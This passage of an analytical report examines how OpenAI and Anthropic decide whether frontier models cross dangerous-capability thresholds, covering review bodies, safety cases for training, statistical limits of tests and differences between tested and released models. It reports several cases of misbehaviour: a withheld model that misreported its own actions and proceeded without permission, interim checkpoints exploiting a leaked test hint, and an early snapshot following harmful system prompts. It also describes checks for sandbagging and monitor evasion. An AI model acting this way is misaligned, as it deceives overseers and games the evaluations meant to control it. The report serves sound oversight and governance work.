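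The two accounts are more similar than they appear, since the Financial Times had also described senior staff taking charge of individual areas. The arrangement could work well if the experts who know most about a risk also assess it. But it may leave no single team responsible for noticing a risk that spans two areas, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to evade monitoring. SAG could catch such a risk, but only if someone gives it the evidence.

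David Robinson, who helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned from OpenAI and criticised it publicly in October. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected that it releases systems and relies on strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and he wanted precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

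Robinson mostly criticizes pace and culture, so his criticism doesn't show that OpenAI got a particular determination wrong. But he was well placed to see the process, and the framework allows the problem he describes. OpenAI sets no minimum time for SAG to read a report and provides a fast track for urgent risks, so a tight launch schedule could shorten the review without anyone breaking a rule.

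### The Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI added a second framework for regulators in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older framework's appendix for how the company makes deployment decisions, so SAG and the leadership keep the same roles.

The newer governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework also covers more kinds of risk. Its four risk areas are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework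 in 2025.

OpenAI divides most of these areas into three tiers of ability. The upper two tiers for biological weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and those for cyberattacks are very close. OpenAI has therefore lowered the amount of harm that counts without lowering the level of ability that triggers concern. A model that could help someone kill 100 people, but not thousands, might fall within the definition of risk and still be in the bottom tier. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release than by testing models beforehand. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

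The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to satisfy regulators, repeats the Critical thresholds for its top tier but leaves out this requirement. The requirement still applies as company policy.

The phrase "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" appears in both frameworks. In the governance framework, OpenAI explicitly applies it both to findings that a model has reached a threshold and to findings that it has not. OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out an ability, but that passing them doesn't necessarily mean a model has reached the threshold. This is a fair description of automated tests. But because the determination also depends on OpenAI's judgment, outsiders can't reproduce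 it from the scores alone and have to rely on OpenAI's explanation of how it weighed them.

The most useful addition is a written justification, which OpenAI must complete before it deploys a covered model. It must explain why OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". SAG's recommendations and any outside advice OpenAI has sought inform the justification. For example, OpenAI might accept the risk from a model on the assumption that only vetted customers can use its hacking abilities. If OpenAI later opened those abilities to everyone, staff could check the justification and see that it no longer applied.

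The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's models in the EU, also oversees the risks covered by the Code of Practice. OpenAI presents material changes to its framework to this board and the Safety and Security Committee, and publishes the reasons for them within 30 days. Its legal department manages the revisions, but SAG and several executives can propose them.

### The rewrite and safety cases for training

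In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in a post that still linked to version 2 and described the safeguards that a Critical model requires. OpenAI thus did not meet its own expectation, though an expectation is weaker than a commitment.

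In the meantime, OpenAI had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of its research involving Astra also remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach.

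The model responsible for the breach had not been released, which exposed a problem of timing in the Preparedness Framework. The framework concentrates on the decision to deploy. It allows OpenAI to assess checkpoints and internal agents, and it requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, but most of its procedures apply shortly before a launch. By then, a model with dangerous abilities may have been running inside the company for months.

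On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for successful behaviour. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear power.

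OpenAI's guidelines would change who can stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, describes a review in which each of several senior leaders can veto the run. These leaders include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head of research or a research vice-president. Before they meet, someone from another team writes a report on possible flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. The Safety and Security Committee would be able to see the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check it.

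This is a much stronger check than SAG's power to recommend, because a single reviewer can stop a run without persuading the others. The reviewers still work for the company, and some are responsible for its research progress. OpenAI tries to counter the resulting pressure by making the senior leader in charge of a run directly accountable for its safety case and by including safety in performance reviews. It also plans to pause a run automatically, without a manager's order, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

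The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning training, not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A model could therefore need every senior reviewer's approval to continue training but only the chief executive's for release. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was already introducing them internally but said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Until that framework is finished, OpenAI can change the guidelines more easily than a formal policy. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter author thezvi doubted the guidelines would be sufficient but thought implementing them fully would be a great improvement.

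OpenAI also decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons mostly unrelated to capability thresholds. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Jain said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The case shows that OpenAI can hold back a model because of its behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether SAG could have done so against the leadership's wishes.

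### Other developers

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds on its tests, meant to warn the company before a model reaches one of those levels. Internal councils review how the company responds. The alert thresholds serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's indicative thresholds, since both are meant to prompt a closer look while there is still time to prepare safeguards.

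Developers have borrowed from one another when writing these policies. OpenAI, for instance, drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for its criteria for choosing which risks to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several features the policies share, including conditions for halting development and oversight from inside and outside the company. METR also stresses that each policy is unique. Two companies can both promise internal oversight even if one gives its reviewers a veto and the other only asks for their advice.

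Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. It could make their procedures easier to compare by settling basic questions such as who must see a safety report before a launch.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI: deployment | OpenAI: training guidelines of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Internal subject-matter experts | OpenAI staff; the framework names no team | The team responsible for the training run |
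| Who reviews | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | SAG, with outside experts if it wants them | Someone from another team, then senior leaders |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse the decision | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
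| Is a written report required first? | Yes for approval of a Risk Report, but not for every deployment | A Capabilities Report for every covered model, and a Safeguards Report at High or Critical | Yes, before a run starts or continues |
| What the developer publishes | Redacted Risk Reports, system cards and some analyses of individual models | Test results and reasons for major deployments, with information on safeguards above the High threshold | Findings from investigations of serious misalignment incidents |

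## What happens when tests cannot show whether a threshold has been crossed?

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have to argue from test scores whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the scores often support more than one conclusion. Since May 2025, both companies have sometimes applied the stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. At other times, they have used judgement to conclude that it had not.

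### Why scores rarely settle the question

Some tests become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort. Once a model gets a perfect score, testers can't use the test to find out how far the model's ability extends beyond the hardest task. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw specified in its instructions, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to break in.

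Tests are also proxies for the ability that matters. A model may know how to correct a laboratory procedure that a novice still couldn't carry out with its help. Cyber tests have a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that the company's simulated networks lack active defenders and the clutter of a real network, which makes the best route of attack easier to find.

Whether a model's score reaches a threshold sometimes depends on how refusals are counted. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the indicative threshold of 80 per cent. It also refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that it doesn't mistake unwillingness for inability, and this raised the score to 90 per cent, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. If Astra had tried to answer all of those questions, its score could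 have been on either side of the threshold.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 attempts. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, *p*, then the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest success rate still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes 20 failures a 5 per cent event:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

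The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 14 per cent, which is high if an attacker can keep trying. In its capture-the-flag tests, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to find, OpenAI measures whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 14 per cent success rate would succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1 per cent, testers would need 299 failures in a row. Running that many trials is practical for an automated quiz but not for a laboratory study.

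In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI warns that its usual error bars can be too narrow when a model makes few attempts and nearly always fails or succeeds. The company calculates them by repeatedly resampling the attempts it observed. If a model failed all 20 attempts, every resample would also contain only failures, so the method would give a success rate of 0 per cent with no margin of error. The method also misses most of the variation between problems, so the error bars don't show how the model would do on a different set.

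### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Part of the evidence for the decision to use them came from an uplift trial, which compares people with and without access to a model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The system card also included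 other biological evaluations by Anthropic, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) and virology tasks.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described performance with Opus 4 as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The size of the improvement was hard to interpret because the control group scored about 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. A fivefold improvement, one of the marks Anthropic used, was therefore impossible. Anthropic staff acknowledged that this ceiling made the measure a bit odd, and said they also measured uplift in several other ways.

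The groups were also small enough that one person could noticeably change the average. In a group of nine, a participant who scores 45 points higher than a typical member raises the average by 5 points. Someone with a good written plan would also still have much to do before they had a weapon.

Anthropic's limited conclusion fit this evidence. It called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. It explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" given the model's improving knowledge of such weapons, a statement Ho and Berg quote in an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Because the policy at the time put the burden of proof on Anthropic, a large but imprecisely measured improvement in a small trial was a good reason not to keep the lighter safeguards.

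### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry on similarly mixed evidence. The agent was better than earlier models at fixing errors in laboratory procedures, but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

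OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version that almost never refused. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. They also thought some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

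OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classified the agent as High anyway because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together push a model past it. This approach is sensible when progress is gradual, because if OpenAI had only asked whether each model was much more dangerous than the last, it might never have classified one as High.

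The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent performed similarly to models such as o3 in OpenAI's tests. That is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but it makes the choice of this particular model look somewhat arbitrary. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision on different grounds, saying that he couldn't be sure whether the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

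For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI had a more explicit rule. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill to a test with an early warning, or "canary", threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

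OpenAI considered high scores on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High cyber ability. A low score on any of them could therefore let OpenAI rule out High, but high scores on all three could not by themselves establish that a model had reached it. At most, they could support classifying the model as High as a precaution.

The model's margin over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also small on some tests. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, the newer model scored 90 per cent and the older one 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag puzzles. If OpenAI treated the models differently because of consistency, its evidence was weak, though that is easier to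 accept when the decision errs towards protection.

According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, but OpenAI said in its own announcement that it did not have definitive evidence of this. Someone who read only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had established that the model reached High, when the company was treating it as High as a precaution.

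### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Despite uncertainty, Anthropic ruled this out for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, relying partly on surveys of its own staff and on judgement.

It makes sense to ask staff because they use the models on real projects for weeks, whereas most automated tests cover self-contained tasks. A junior researcher also has to notice when an experiment has become pointless, or remember why a colleague abandoned an idea last month, and these abilities are hard to test. Staff who have tried to delegate such work to a model have evidence about its abilities that test scores don't capture.

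Their answers are still weak evidence that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. Employees have a stake in the company, and they may disagree about what "fully" automating a job means. They also have to guess what the model could do with better tools than they have tried. Even if none of 20 employees thought a model could replace a junior researcher, by the earlier calculation up to 14 per cent of similar employees could disagree. A larger survey would narrow that range, but wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share.

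Anthropic stated without qualification that Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", despite its misgivings about how subjective the assessment was. The company still bore the burden of proof in February 2026, so it was in effect treating surveys and judgement as enough to meet that burden.

If Anthropic had decided otherwise, it would have had to write an affirmative case, a document that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them. It published a sabotage report anyway, which covered some of the same material and was a partial precaution.

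### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI needed different evidence to establish that Astra had Critical cyber ability. A model meets this threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

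OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of preliminary results and expert assessments. It then acted as though the model might have reached the level, pausing some internal work and monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

OpenAI's next tests addressed some of the earlier weaknesses. To avoid the contamination in ExploitBench, OpenAI built a version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

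The strongest evidence came from long experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies working on parts of the task. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the browser build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, it found flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

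On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it "now believe[s]" Astra meets the threshold. The experiments are much better evidence than a benchmark score because the model did almost exactly what the threshold describes. But OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra's success against a browser and an operating system, along with the other results, showed that it could attack "many" hardened systems.

Results from Irregular, an outside security company, make that judgement harder. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. But if those seven were a random sample of similar targets, the failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up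 to 35 per cent. OpenAI's designation looks reasonable, but someone who interpreted "many" strictly could have waited for results on more targets.

### The higher biological thresholds

OpenAI was much less certain about Astra's biological abilities. It kept the model at High as a precaution because Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. It is considering retiring two of those three tests because they may have saturated. OpenAI says laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

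To decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI looked for signs that the model could help an expert design a new biological threat. OpenAI used four prediction tasks as proxies, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package genetic material | 0.528 | 0.600 |
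| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronavirus and receptor pairs allow cell entry | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach any of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. On the first task, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI describes the thresholds for the three new tasks as preliminary and difficult to set. It chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a data-based baseline for the last task. Expert opinion therefore played a part in this decision too, though OpenAI used it to set the thresholds rather than to judge the model directly.

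The two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how a proxy can fail. In one, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". The final version scored zero on this test, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent.

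Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the first but not the second, which it had revised in May to better match the threat it was worried about. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever the tests for non-novel weapons show, so the finding on novel weapons matters more.

### Is precaution a good rule?

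The main argument for precautionary classification is that leaving out safeguards a model needs can do far more harm than adding safeguards it doesn't need. Let *q* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *H* the expected harm that stronger safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of those safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when *qH* > *C*. If *H* includes thousands of deaths, even a small *q* can justify a considerable expense. Waiting for a definitive laboratory study would leave people exposed to that risk.

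Precaution also guards against developers' commercial incentive to interpret unclear test results favourably. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI has since described this as an established practice, saying in its May 2026 governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

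OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, including for people doing legitimate defensive work. If the safeguards mistakenly block someone trying to fix a vulnerability, the flaw could stay open longer. These problems are a reason to make the safeguards more precise, but they do little to show that OpenAI should have assumed the model was harmless.

A stronger objection is that a developer can keep relying on precautions and never establish whether its model crosses the threshold. OpenAI repeated its wording about ChatGPT agent almost unchanged for GPT-5, and 14 months after the agent's release OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology on a precautionary basis. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for the study that would settle the question. Governments and other companies then can't tell whether the model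 would help a novice build a weapon or the tests were just inconclusive. Those two situations call for different responses, especially from anyone deciding whether to regulate models that lack similar safeguards.

OpenAI has used firmer language at least once in biology. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model, OpenAI says that its evaluation results "met our threshold for High capability", though this wording refers to the results rather than to the model itself.

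It is also much easier for a developer to err on the side of caution when the next set of safeguards is ready. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it had built the protections. It had no equally complete set for automated research, and it ruled out that threshold for Opus 4.6 despite its doubts. It also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the newer research threshold, again with uncertainty. These few cases don't prove that the availability of safeguards influenced the findings, but they show that the same kind of doubt can lead to opposite classifications.

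OpenAI's response to Astra in August is a partial exception, because the company paused work that did not yet meet its stricter controls. A developer can act on a "cannot rule out" finding before its safeguards are ready, but only if it is willing to pause the affected work until they are.

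## Is the model that was tested the model that is released?

Developers usually base a determination about a released model on tests of several versions, and it's possible that none of these is exactly the product customers use. Training continues after the first tests, testers remove the model's refusals, and the product adds tools and filters. The determination holds for the product only if these differences wouldn't change it.

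The gap between a test score and what users can do has three parts. If testers measure an ability *m* and users can get an ability *r* out of the product, then:

*r* − *m* = ability the testers failed to bring out + change from later training + change from the product's tools and settings

The last two parts can be negative, since training sometimes makes a model worse at a task. Even if all three parts are small, together they can put the product over a threshold. Suppose a model scores 70 against a threshold of 80, and the parts are 4, 3 and 5 points. The product then scores 82, although no two of the changes would have been enough to reach 80.

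### How the versions come apart

Tests on an early checkpoint tend to understate the released model's ability because the model is still learning. They can also make its behaviour look worse than it will be at release, because the developer hasn't finished correcting it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 occasionally agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when given certain instructions. Anthropic says that further training largely resolved this. Early results are still useful as a warning, as they were for Astra.

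Testing a variant trained not to refuse, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", overstates the help an ordinary user would get. A capability test should err in that direction. The variant can still understate the released model's ability if the developer made it from an earlier checkpoint, or if removing the refusals damaged other skills. Testing it also gives no evidence about how often the released model refuses.

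External evaluators who get a near-final version for only a few days are likely to understate its ability, because they have little time to build tools or investigate failed runs. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Evaluators may also report bad behaviour that the developer fixes before release, so their findings make the final model look worse than it is.

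Products often let a model do more than it could in a basic test. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with a "max" reasoning effort and an "ultra" mode that uses subagents. Tests at lower settings would understate what customers could do with it. Safety precautions can also make tests understate a model's abilities. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has held that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, but its coding product, Codex, runs on customers' own computers. If the company tests dangerous abilities offline too, it may miss some that depend on the internet.

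Product safeguards such as classifiers and account monitoring reduce the risk of misuse, so a test without them overstates the residual risk. But developers can change these safeguards without changing the model. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has the same cyber safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5, except that all users can search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic made that change to help defenders, but test results for the old safeguards would not fully apply to the new ones.

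Updates after release can change a safety determination in either direction. Three months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and published a *System Card Addendum* (2025), which includes new evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic explains unusually clearly which results it used to assess Opus 4. It tested several checkpoints with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints, and the final release candidate. It generally repeated every evaluation on each one, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Some checkpoints did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic included the scores from all of them in the capabilities report for its executives, board and trust, and called this approach conservative.

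Relying on the highest score makes a developer less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to raise a false alarm. If five snapshots are equally able and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 4.7 points above their true ability. The best results in different areas may also come from different snapshots, so the combined results may not match any single model.

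The public saw fewer test results than the executives did. Anthropic's system card gave results for the final, deployed model unless it stated otherwise, so readers could not reconstruct all the scores behind the decision.

The card shows that a model's test results can depend heavily on its set-up. On clearly harmful requests, Opus 4 failed to give a harmless answer 1.57 per cent of the time, or 1.24 per cent with its ASL-3 safeguards added. The margins of error are about 0.3 points each, so chance could explain that difference, but on biology requests the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. Reasoning mode, which users control, made a larger difference overall, with failure rates of 2.08 per cent in standard mode and 1.06 per cent with extended thinking. These figures measure the model's willingness to help with harmful requests rather than its ability to do so.

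Outside testers had an early Opus 4 snapshot with a serious fault. It was too willing to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. *notes on claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that this fault accounted for most, but not all, of the testers' findings. Anthropic called the increase in bad behaviour over an earlier model "highly concerning". It had no results from the same tests on the final model, so it relied on similar scenarios, including some from its own automated audit. The findings probably overstated the danger of the released model, but only repeating the original tests could have shown by how much.

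Anthropic compared versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbagging, according to its description quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another Claude model graded 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Researchers reviewed the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. They also manually checked cases where scores had fallen a lot between earlier and later checkpoints. Early results are worth keeping because a sudden drop could mean that a model has learned to hide an ability.

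Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 again reports results from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless otherwise noted. Anthropic based its determination on the release candidate and on the trend across earlier snapshots. For at least one test, on running influence campaigns, the card reports results for both the helpful-only version and the fully trained version. The fully trained version refused, which alone would not have shown whether the model lacked the ability. The helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign by itself.

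OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists the testing done before release, which included OpenAI's full suite of pre-deployment evaluations, targeted red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. This shows how much testing OpenAI did, but readers also need to know which version of the model was used in each test. Interim versions of Astra, for example, used a leaked hint on a protein design test. If OpenAI had counted the best score from any checkpoint, it could have mistaken use of the hint for skill at protein design.

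A version of a model whose product settings let it reason for longer can need its own safety determination. One example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends more computation on reasoning. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists it alongside Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as a model whose developer took precautions because it might have reached a biological threshold. METR gives no figures for how much the extra reasoning raised its scores.

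### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Developers don't always repeat the full set of tests for a new model. Anthropic says it may skip expensive tests such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low, noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model.

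This saves effort, but the comparison can be close. On automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as the stronger Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic cited additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still ahead and concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. That conclusion may be correct, but the automated scores alone could not establish it.

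The EU Code sets conditions for this kind of reasoning. Its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher on up-to-date, lightweight tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
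- the developer knows of no other difference in ability, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. This should stop small increases from accumulating unnoticed. If five successive updates each add 2 points, the last is 10 points above the fully assessed model, even though it is only 2 points above the one before it. Models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as references without such an assessment, though this exception matters less as newer models become more capable.

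The requirement on scores is hard to apply because test scores vary by chance. Suppose two models each take a 100-question test and are expected to get about 70 per cent right. Random error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 6.5 percentage points. A model that is truly 6 points better would score no higher than the reference model nearly one time in five. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough for such errors but gives no figure. The comparison is even harder when models score near the top of a test.

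A developer also has to judge similarity separately for each risk, because comparing capabilities alone can miss a difference in alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but that its alignment risk, while still very low, was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

Under the Code, a developer does not need independent external evaluations for a risk on which the new model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer can also be exempt from publishing a summary. Outsiders may therefore have the least evidence when the developer relies most on its own comparison. If the reference model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing parts of the assessment.

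### When a developer has to look again

Under the Code, developers should reassess a model when it changes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which summarises how the company intends to comply, is worded more loosely in several places.

| | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests between full assessments | Required at trigger points chosen by the developer | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed |
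| A deliberate change that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Finish the full assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market | Update the report "as appropriate" after an assessment |
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Give the AI Office an updated report | Decide whether an update is needed |
| Exemption for an unchanged model | Its abilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools or other resources are unchanged | Its capabilities have not materially changed |
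| Exemption for a coming release | The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to do so |

Both also exempt a model that is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI calls its framework a public summary, so its internal rules may be stricter, and its promise to comply with the Code covers more than the summary states. But someone who followed only OpenAI's wording could skip a six-monthly update after giving a model new tools, if the model's underlying abilities had not changed. Planned releases can also be cancelled or delayed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and if it had postponed an update because that stronger model was coming, the old report would have remained in place.

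Triggers for testing can be much more specific. METR's example framework suggests tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training (training after the initial training), and before the developer gives a model new tools or lets more teams use it. Anthropic's older policy also included a numerical trigger in its definition of a "notably more capable" model.

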